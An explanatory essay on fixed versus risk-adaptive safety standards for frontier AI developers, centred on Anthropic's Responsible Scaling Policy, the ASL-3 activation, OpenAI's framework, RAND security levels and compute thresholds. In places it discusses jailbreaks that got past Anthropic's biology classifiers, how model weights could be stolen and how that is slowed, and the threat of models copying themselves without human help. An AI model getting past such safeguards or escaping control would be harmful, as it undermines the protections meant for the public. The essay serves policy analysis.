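# Fixed and risk-adaptive safety standards for AI developers

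## What safety standards for AI developers require, and two ways of writing them

A safety standard for AI developers sets out what a company must do to keep the models it trains from causing serious harm through misuse, theft or a model acting outside anyone's control. Some standards are laws, and others are policies that companies write for themselves. A standard can be fixed or risk-adaptive, and two invented rules illustrate the difference.

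Under the filter rule, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must run behind a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Under the risk rule, the developer must show that the risk of someone making such a weapon with its model is below a stated level. An inspector could check the filter rule in an afternoon by looking up the size of the training run and confirming that the filter is on. To check the risk rule, the inspector would have to review the developer's risk estimate and all its assumptions. If someone publishes a way to get past the filter, the developer still complies with the filter rule but violates the risk rule until it adds a better safeguard. If the developer's estimate was wrong from the start, or managers lowered it because an accurate figure would have delayed a launch, the developer appears to meet the risk rule and may have no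 filter at all.

The filter rule is a *fixed standard*, which specifies in advance the safeguards or level of protection that must be in place, regardless of the current threat assessment. The risk rule is a *risk-adaptive standard*, under which a threat assessment determines the required safeguards, so they change when the assessment changes.

Companies, US states and the European Union all set such standards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The EU has the AI Act and a Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

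### The terms

These standards apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define this group differently, but usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the two best-known thresholds: 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions an alternative, the threshold of $100 million in training costs in a California bill that the governor vetoed. Compute is a convenient threshold because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor measure of danger. Schuett and colleagues call it a proxy for capability,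 which is itself only a proxy for risk, and they see it as an initial filter for identifying which developers must do a proper risk assessment.

A *safeguard* is a measure that makes misuse, theft or uncontrolled action of a model less likely or less harmful. Examples include the filter above and access controls around a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

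Which safeguards make sense depends on the *threat model*, a description of who or what could cause harm with or through a model, by which steps, and with what result. Biological weapons are among the most common subjects. In a typical threat model, a person with some undergraduate science uses a model to fill the gaps in his knowledge and makes a known pathogen that he could not have made alone. A *capability threshold* is based on such a threat model and states the level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In the policy that METR quotes, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that crosses this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

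*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. If people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get weapons advice from a model and the filter stops 950, the residual risk comes from the other 50, and from any stolen copy that has no filter. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what already exists. A model adds little if it helps a novice no more than one he can already download for free, even if its answers look alarming. *Risk tolerance* is the level of residual risk that a standard accepts, and company policies have tended to put it in words. METR quotes Anthropic aiming at "acceptable levels" and OpenAI at risks "sufficiently minimized". Neither phrase contains a number, so someone has to judge what counts as acceptable or sufficient. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, lean more heavily on benchmark scores, but these measure what a model can do, not the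 harm that remains after the safeguards.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer states how large it thinks the risks from its models are, and why. A *conformity audit* is an outside check of whether the developer met written requirements, such as having a filter turned on. An *adequacy audit* is an outside check of whether the developer's measures are enough for the risk, such as whether the filter stops the people it needs to stop.

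### Four designs for a rule

The debate over how to write safety rules is much older than chatbots. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules with a two-by-two grid, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) adapted for high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. The grid classifies rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address a single link in the causal chain or the whole problem. American car regulation includes both narrow and broad rules. The road-safety agency writes separate standards for different parts of the crash problem, such as lighting, braking and occupant protection. For fuel economy, it sets an average for the whole fleet and lets the carmaker choose weight and engine size.

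Here is the grid with an invented AI requirement in each cell.

| | Commands an action | Commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| **One link in the chain** | *Prescriptive:* run a filter of a named type on every request | *Performance-based:* the filter must stop a stated share of the harmful requests in a standard test |
| **The whole problem** | *Management-based:* work out how the model could cause a catastrophe, plan against it, and revise the plan at set intervals | *General duty:* do not let the model cause a catastrophe, and face penalties if it does |

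A prescriptive rule is easy to follow and check, but it is the least directly tied to the harm, and it leaves a developer little room to use something better. A performance rule gives that room, but the regulator needs a measurement it can trust, and firms may learn to pass the test and nothing else. Management-based rules work where nobody can measure the outcome directly, but they require more skill from the regulator's staff, who must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. A general duty addresses the harm directly. American workplace law, for example, requires employers to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards". But the penalty comes after the harm, and bankruptcy limits what a firm can pay, so the National Academies doubt that liability can be the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

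Real rules do not always fit in one cell. The risk rule from the opening requires a result (risk below a level) and also an action (showing it), and the National Academies class safety-case regimes as management-based because of the second requirement. Their list of names in common use also puts "performance-based" in two of the four cells. And a rule about results can turn out to be a rule about means. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, Coglianese (2019) told two pipeline-safety committees that an ends-based rule gives no extra flexibility if there is only one way to reach the end. For example, if only one type of filter can pass the standard test, the rule in effect requires that type of filter.

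### Why fixed and risk-adaptive is a separate question

Whether a standard is fixed or risk-adaptive depends on whether its requirements change when the threat assessment changes. The grid classifies rules by what they require, so equating fixed standards with prescriptive rules and risk-adaptive standards with all the others is a mistake.

A rule about results can be fixed. OpenAI's biology threshold, in the version that METR quotes, measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline doesn't change as free tools improve. Fixing the baseline is reasonable because if each new model were compared only with last year's, every increase might look small while the total grew very large. The drawback is that the threshold can require safeguards on a model with almost no marginal risk, because equally helpful models are already widely available.

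Prescriptive rules can change as risks change. An agency could review the threats every month and reissue its list of compulsory filters to match, with each item still a plain order. The duty to remove "recognized hazards" expands without being rewritten, as people come to recognise more of them. A management-based rule usually adapts because it makes the firm reassess its risks, but a plan that a developer writes once and files away stays fixed.

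### Choosing a design

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) considers when a regulator should use each type of rule. It classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls "technology-based", intervene when the firm acts, performance rules when its output appears, and management-based rules when it plans. The paper leaves out general duties. If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, any of the three types of rule could give the best result, because the regulator could write an infinitely detailed rule and keep it up to date. Since research, monitoring and enforcement do cost money, the choice depends on two conditions.

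Which type of rule works best depends on two factors. The first is how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time. If most firms work in the same way and their technology is stable, a regulator can find a good method once and require everyone to use it. The second is how cheaply the regulator can measure the output it cares about, or something that tracks it closely. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure because a regulator can calculate emissions from the fuel a plant burns. Performance rules work well when firms differ but measurement is cheap, and prescriptive rules work well when firms are alike but measurement is expensive. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest argument for management-based rules in industries where firms differ and nobody can measure their output well. Meat processing is one of their examples. Inspectors who looked at and smelled carcasses had trouble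 catching microbes, so in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to find the points in its own process where contamination could get in, set limits there and monitor them.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge a weakness in the argument. They assume that firms know better than the government how their conduct leads to harm, but also that firms lack the motive to spend what safety costs or to reveal what they know. The gains from letting firms plan are therefore only potential. If the regulator cannot make firms consider the public's interest in their plans and then carry the plans out, it gets only written plans and no added safety.

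Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that rules, because they generalise, need a fairly stable class of things to regulate and problems with well-understood causes. AI has neither, since the same technology steers cars, ranks posts and sorts job applicants, the harms differ between uses, and both models and uses keep changing. A regulator who prescribes specific measures in advance will therefore often choose the wrong ones. For example, if a regulator bans racial variables in AI models, a model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and the ban may stop its developer from looking for the problem. Coglianese and Crum would rather require each firm to document what its system is for, search for ways it could fail, test it adversarially, correct what it finds and repeat the process, while outside auditors monitor it. They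 do allow narrow prescriptive rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring chatbots to give crisis hotline details when asked about self-harm.

This reasoning applies only partly to frontier developers. Much of the variety Coglianese and Crum describe is between self-driving cars, social media and hiring software, while frontier developers are a small group doing rather similar work. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, eleven cover the security of model weights and all twelve cover safeguards at deployment. For a task like protecting weights from theft, the firms may be alike enough for a common rule. Schuett and colleagues likewise think regulators could already write some requirements as specific rules, though they favor starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision. The argument from speed applies much better. So does the argument from measurement,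 since catastrophes are rare and a year without one gives a regulator very little evidence of whether the safeguards were good.

One objection to management-based regulation is that a developer may plan in good faith and still miss the risk that matters. Such regulation begins with the firm identifying its risks, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper written with funding from Microsoft. But an AI agent chooses its own means to the goal a user gives it, so its actions can surprise everyone. Developers also know their model's failings but not how people will use it, and users know their own plans but not the model's failings. The objection applies to every risk-adaptive standard, because the safeguards can be no better than the risk assessment behind them.

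### Drift

*Drift* is a growing mismatch between what a standard requires or rewards and the risk it was written to reduce. Coglianese and Lazer note that both prescriptive rules and uniform performance rules can require too much where the danger is small and too little where it is large. Through drift, a rule that fitted the risk well when it was adopted can develop either problem.

Suppose the filter required by the earlier rule reads chat messages, and the developer then connects the model to laboratory software, where the dangerous steps no longer pass through the chat. The developer still complies because the filter is on, but there is now too little protection. Or suppose every company selling synthetic DNA starts to screen its orders so well that the route the filter guards is closed. The filter still refuses vaccine researchers and takes up engineers' time, but its protection is no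 longer needed. The compute threshold in the same rule can become too lax and too strict at the same time. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model can be trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, while some models above the threshold may be no more capable than those anyone can download.

A risk-adaptive standard avoids this problem only while its risk assessment is current. For example, a developer may remove a filter because a spring estimate showed little danger, then give the model new tools in summer and never repeat the estimate.

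## How a fixed standard turns a threshold into required safeguards

A company that writes a fixed standard for its future models has to decide, before the models exist, which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and what those safeguards should be. It then tests each new model. If a model has those abilities, the company must put the safeguards in place before it continues training or releases the model. Anthropic followed this sequence from September 2023 until February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with a more flexible design.

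Such a policy pairs each ability with a set of safeguards in advance, and test results determine which set applies to a model. This testing does not make the policy risk-adaptive, because a new view of the threat changes the pairings only if the company amends the text.

### The sequence in version 1.0

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. ASL-1 covers models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and requires no safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, which could give some information about weapons but too unreliably to be of much use. ASL-3 begins where a model substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands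 of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. The first was to make deliberate mass harm substantially easier than search engines and textbooks already did, though Anthropic had not yet set a numerical threshold for this. The second was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. To check for these signs, testers would give the model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to existing web software. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved quickly. It reached the ASL-3 threshold if it passed half the tasks.

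Models keep improving during training, and tests take time, so a model could become dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic dealt with this by testing after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* and by setting the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved, so a model trained more efficiently counts as a bigger one. The plain compute thresholds in the EU and US rules don't make this correction. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, a sixfold buffer means the test triggers at 100. In the worst case, the model is at 99 units at one test, just too low to trigger it, and at 396 by the next. That is still well below 600, so training can continue while the testers finish. With a threefold buffer, the test would trigger at 200 units, and a model at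 199 could reach 796 by the next test.

If a test triggered and the stronger security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and study the model. If the model was close to the danger line, Anthropic had to wait for the safeguards before continuing. If the model had already crossed the line, Anthropic would lock down its weights at once and consider deleting them. Even the strictest version of the policy left some room for judgement, because Anthropic could write a new test, update the policy with its board's approval and continue if the study showed that the original test had been too cautious.

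The policy controlled training and release separately. Security against theft had to be ready before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, because a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. Protections against misuse had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

### Fewer numbers, more argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the sequence but abandoned several of the numbers, most of them in an October 2024 revision. Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer because it no longer thought the science of testing was good enough to justify a precise figure. The autonomy tasks became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and preparation but no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, because Anthropic had come to believe that a model with those abilities would not need it. Full testing now followed a fourfold increase in effective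 compute or six months of other improvements, instead of three. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

Anthropic had to argue that a model was clearly below each threshold, rather than check it against a pass mark. It had to map the likely ways of causing harm, run tests, show that testers with an attacker's resources could not get dangerous help from a version of the model without safety training, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and reported it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

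Version 2.2 had four thresholds. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written |
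| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case as well |

For the AI R&D-5 threshold, Anthropic defined "dramatically" as two years of growth in effective compute, at the average 2018–2024 rate, within one year. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold is roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. The written case for AI R&D-4 is less fixed than the rest of the table, because the policy lists the kinds of evidence the case should contain but doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough.

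When a model needed ASL-3 and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a subject or passing those questions to a weaker model. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights. It also had to stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the security standard was in place. Such stopping rules were common in company policies by the end of 2025. Nine of the twelve that METR compared had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

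### What ASL-3 required

The ASL-3 deployment standard deals with misuse. It required Anthropic to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts to get the dangerous help in question. Anthropic needed several layers of defence, so that one could stop an attack that got past another, and expert testers acting as attackers had to find it very hard to get such help consistently. Anthropic also had to fix weaknesses quickly and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was still working. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, could have a less restricted version if other controls gave the same assurance.

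The security standard specifies which attackers the model's weights must be protected from. Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state hackers whose campaigns target many organisations. State programmes that target Anthropic in particular were out of scope, as were about ten private groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model would add little to the harm such attackers could already do.

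On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard further by excluding sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. On 22 May, it announced that a model would run under ASL-3 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's reason for the change was that the weapons threat behind CBRN-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is likelier to result from a widely shared trick for getting past the filters than from an employee with a stolen copy. The argument is plausible, but the standard was not very fixed if Anthropic could change it eight days before announcing that it had applied it.

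### The activation of May 2025

Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2, though it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on several such tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model presented alongside Opus 4, under ASL-2.

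The burden of proof decided the outcome here. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its own, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and could not show that it was low. If the policy had required ASL-3 only for models that Anthropic had shown to be dangerous, Opus 4 would have run with the weaker safeguards all that time.

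The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. To build them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups (forbidden, acceptable but close to the threat, and plainly harmless), then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything they had missed, and outsiders could earn rewards for reporting weaknesses.

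These measures were aimed at *universal jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works reliably across many harmful questions. Anthropic concentrated on these, rather than on stopping every leak of forbidden information, because the experts it consulted thought that making a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so a would-be attacker would need help repeatedly.

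Anthropic's announcement of the ASL-3 protections mentions more than 100 security controls. Many are ordinary good practice, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. A less usual one limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, this limit makes them slow to steal. If the weights filled one terabyte, a thief could copy them out in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than a day at ten megabytes per second, giving the security team that long to notice the theft.

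### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

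The two levels differ in when safeguards must start. For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls during development and strong safeguards against misuse before deployment. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI's framework mainly fixes the capability threshold that triggers action. It doesn't define the safeguards that must follow, so two executives could agree that a model is Critical and disagree about what to do next. Anthropic's ASL-3 standards were more specific, but they also contained phrases that needed interpretation, such as "highly protected".

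### What exactly a standard can fix

The most rigid kind of standard is a list of controls. The security appendix in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy came close to this. For ASL-3, it called for cryptographically signed software, central storage of sensitive weights, and controls that need more than one person to operate. The policy also required Anthropic to keep records of an ASL-3 model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. An auditor can check such items one by one, but the list may miss a way in that an attacker could find.

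A standard can also set a required level of performance without specifying how to meet it. Version 1.0 did this by requiring Anthropic to fix newly discovered jailbreaks promptly, for instance within half the time a catastrophe would realistically take. If an attacker would need ten days to cause a catastrophe with a new jailbreak, Anthropic would have five days to fix it, and could choose whether to do so with a better classifier or by cutting off access. The difficulty is that the ten-day figure is an estimate.

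A standard can also specify which attackers a developer's security must stop, as ASL-3 security does. The best-known scale defined this way has five security levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research institute.

| Level | Whom the defences should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy openings and make only a moderate effort |
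| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading cyber powers, such as a major state's intelligence agency |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those powers |

Anthropic consulted the people who wrote that report when drawing up its first security commitments, and its levels clearly resemble the report's. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, which is close to SL2. ASL-3 is close to SL3, except that since May 2025 it no longer covers the insiders who are hardest to stop. Karnofsky quotes the RAND report's judgement that SL5, the highest level, is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

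A standard that names the attackers a developer must withstand requires the developer to keep updating its controls as those attackers improve, even though the text stays the same. This is an advantage over a list of required controls. However, nobody can check compliance directly, because an auditor cannot have a real crime syndicate test the controls. The auditor has to hire testers, who may be less skilled than the criminals.

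Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic moved away from lists and towards the other two kinds so that it could change its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. The move was incomplete, as Version 2.2 still included an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security or closely related work. That describes effort, and a company with poor defences could also meet it.

### The case for fixed rules

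Safeguards take time to build, and a company can start early only if it knows what it will need. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that adequate security for an ASL-4 model would require new research and several years of planning. A developer that learns its requirements from a threat assessment a few weeks before launch has no time for that. Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3 is a modest example of starting early. It had begun work on the security measures by September 2023, when it published the first version of the standard, 20 months before it released a model under ASL-3. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not that model turned out to need them.

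Fixed rules are also cheaper to enforce. An inspector could check the filter rule in an afternoon, for example. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to have a third party review its compliance about once a year, but only on procedure. A reviewer could establish whether the tests took place on time and the right people signed the reports without having to assess bioweapons risk. Such a review costs less because it leaves out the harder question of whether the safeguards were good enough.

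Setting a threshold early also reduces the influence of self-interest. It is easier for a company to be honest about what would be dangerous two years ahead, when it does not yet have a finished model waiting for release, customers expecting it and a rival about to launch. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a baseline that excluded other companies' models, because otherwise each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to somebody else's. A company deciding this in the middle of a race would be tempted to include them. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

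That second footnote also shows the limits of the argument from self-interest when a company writes its own policy, since Anthropic's board could change the text at any time after consulting the Trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Karnofsky published his essay, wrote in the comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He thought that a policy the company can rewrite whenever it likes is hardly a commitment. Karnofsky answered that revising the policy took him a year of hard work, and that a commitment based on a wrong forecast can stop a company from doing the right thing later. I think most readers would say that both are right about different rules, since a law can more easily provide the firmness Habryka wants but would also make the mistakes Karnofsky fears worse.

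### Evidence that the rule got work done

The remaining argument for fixed rules is that they make a company do things it would otherwise put off, and there is some evidence for this. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks, on the subjects the classifiers cover, without something very like the Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the products and keep them fast and cheap, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and the companies that sell access to Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and many had their own ideas of what was dangerous. A public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason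 to cooperate.

This is one insider's testimony, and we can't know what would have happened in 2024 without the policy. His account carries some weight because Karnofsky was arguing for replacing the old policy and had no need to exaggerate its benefits. He is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He thinks the effect on security was mixed, since the work on protecting weights may have drawn attention from duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. He concludes that a fixed goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He did not think the expected ASL-4 goals were achievable in the time available, and he felt pressure to judge that models had not reached the thresholds that would make those goals apply.

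Habryka doubts that the jailbreak work counts as a success. He estimated that anyone could get past the safeguards of any current model in about ten hours. A serious attempt to build a biological weapon takes far longer, so the filters would delay it only slightly. His estimate was for jailbreaks that work on a single question, which he thought was the relevant comparison. He conceded that nobody had published a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop, and that the one from the UK's AI Security Institute had taken many months. He also said that Anthropic might still have met the ASL-3 standard, and that he had spent only about five hours on the question and could be wrong.

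Other commenters disputed the estimate. One noted that a publicised jailbreak cited in the discussion concerned a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time. The people behind that jailbreak acknowledged that they had missed this. They had since found a general method that worked against the biology filters, after about 40 person-hours. They reported it, and the weakness was repaired. Commenters also argued that Anthropic's monitoring can more easily catch an attacker who tries many prompts, and that a novice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

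Forty hours is more than ten, but still little for a group prepared to spend a year on a weapon. Those forty hours were also the work of skilled jailbreakers, whereas the CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with only basic technical training. How much the filters reduce the risk therefore depends largely on whether such people can find or hire a skilled jailbreaker before Anthropic notices and fixes the weakness, and the commenters had no data on that.

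## How risks change while the required safeguards stay the same

An invented example shows how a fixed standard can drift away from its risk although nobody has rewritten it or broken it.

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how often people use a certain model to shut down a hospital's computers. The expected number of successful attacks a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, times the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to block. When the regulator writes its rule, people make about 20 attempts a year. Each has a 1% chance of success if the model helps, and a filter blocks 90% of attempts. That gives 20 × 1% × 10% = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. The regulator decides that it can tolerate exactly this much risk and requires the developer to run the filter.

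Two years later, the model is better at hacking, and people have shared tricks for getting past the filter. An attempt with the model's help now succeeds 3% of the time, and the filter blocks only 70% of attempts. The expected number of attacks is 20 × 3% × 30% = 0.18 a year, or one every five or six years. That is nine times the tolerance, yet an inspector would find the filter switched on and the developer in full compliance. Restoring the filter's original 90% block rate would only reduce the expected number to 0.06 a year. The filter would have to block about 97% of attempts to get back to the tolerance of 0.02.

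The filter may also prevent fewer attacks than the developer thinks. Without it, all 20 people would get the model's help, and 20 × 3% = 0.6 attacks a year would succeed, so the filter seems to prevent 0.42. But some of the 14 people it blocks will look elsewhere. If half of them turn to a comparable model with no filter, they will carry out 7 × 3% = 0.21 successful attacks a year. The filter then prevents only 0.21 attacks a year, and the hospitals face 0.39, more than twice the 0.18 from the developer's own model.

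Regulators rarely have numbers this good, and for the worst catastrophes nobody knows the chance of success even roughly. The calculation still helps show where a mismatch between risks and required safeguards can come from. Models and attackers can improve, a dangerous model can fall outside the rule, other suppliers can offer the same help without safeguards, and harm can occur in a way the calculation left out.

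### Models and attackers improve

Hacking is a good field for measuring how fast a model's abilities can rise, because testers can set a task and see whether the model completes it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024.

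The revision matters for a rule meant to last. Over two years, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the length of the tasks by 8, while 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. Tasks that start at 16 minutes would therefore reach about two hours at the slower rate and nine hours at the faster one. A regulator who drafted a two-year rule in November 2025 using the institute's estimate would have learned three months later that the forecast was probably too low by a factor of four. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

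A separate measurement found a similar trend. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure AI offensive cyber capabilities and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

These figures can't be used directly in the hospital calculation. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests cannot show how much further its ability extends. The institute also runs longer exercises on simulated company networks, but nobody defends those networks. A model that handles tasks 34 times as long will not necessarily succeed in 34 times as many attacks on a real hospital, whose staff may also be using AI to find and repair weaknesses. The tests are good evidence that attacks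 on undefended targets are becoming more likely to succeed, but much weaker evidence of how fast this is happening for defended targets.

After AISI had tested Mythos Preview, it received a later version of the same model, which became the first to complete both simulated networks. The later version succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other, which no model had solved before. A rule that requires tests only when a developer launches a new model could miss an improvement like this.

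Test results also depend on how much work a model may do on each task. AISI normally limits it to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate a task length. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. An attacker who can pay for more tokens can therefore do more with the same model, and a standard that sets a low token limit for tests will underestimate what such an attacker can do.

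The share of attempts that the filter blocks also fell in the example, but there is less evidence about this number. It can rise too, as it did when Anthropic repaired its biology filters after outsiders reported a way past them. The example assumes that the developer doesn't change its filter, which a rule that merely requires a filter would allow.

### Compute thresholds stop picking out the dangerous models

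Required safeguards apply only to the models that a rule covers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the National Law Review. In both states, most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

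Such a line becomes outdated as training methods improve. If they become *g* times more efficient each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table applies this formula to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
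|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

If the compute needed to repeat the result falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could repeat it after two years with barely more compute than the EU's threshold. At a factor of 6, the compute needed would be well below the threshold.

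Researchers disagree about how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× a year, based on research published in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes one of the more careful calculations, separating the part of a model's measured ability that comes from compute from the part that comes from better methods. Among the most capable models, better methods added 0.297 units of ability a year, while multiplying the training compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying the compute by *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6. But when the researchers repeated the calculation on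 three families of models, their answers ranged from 1 to 50.

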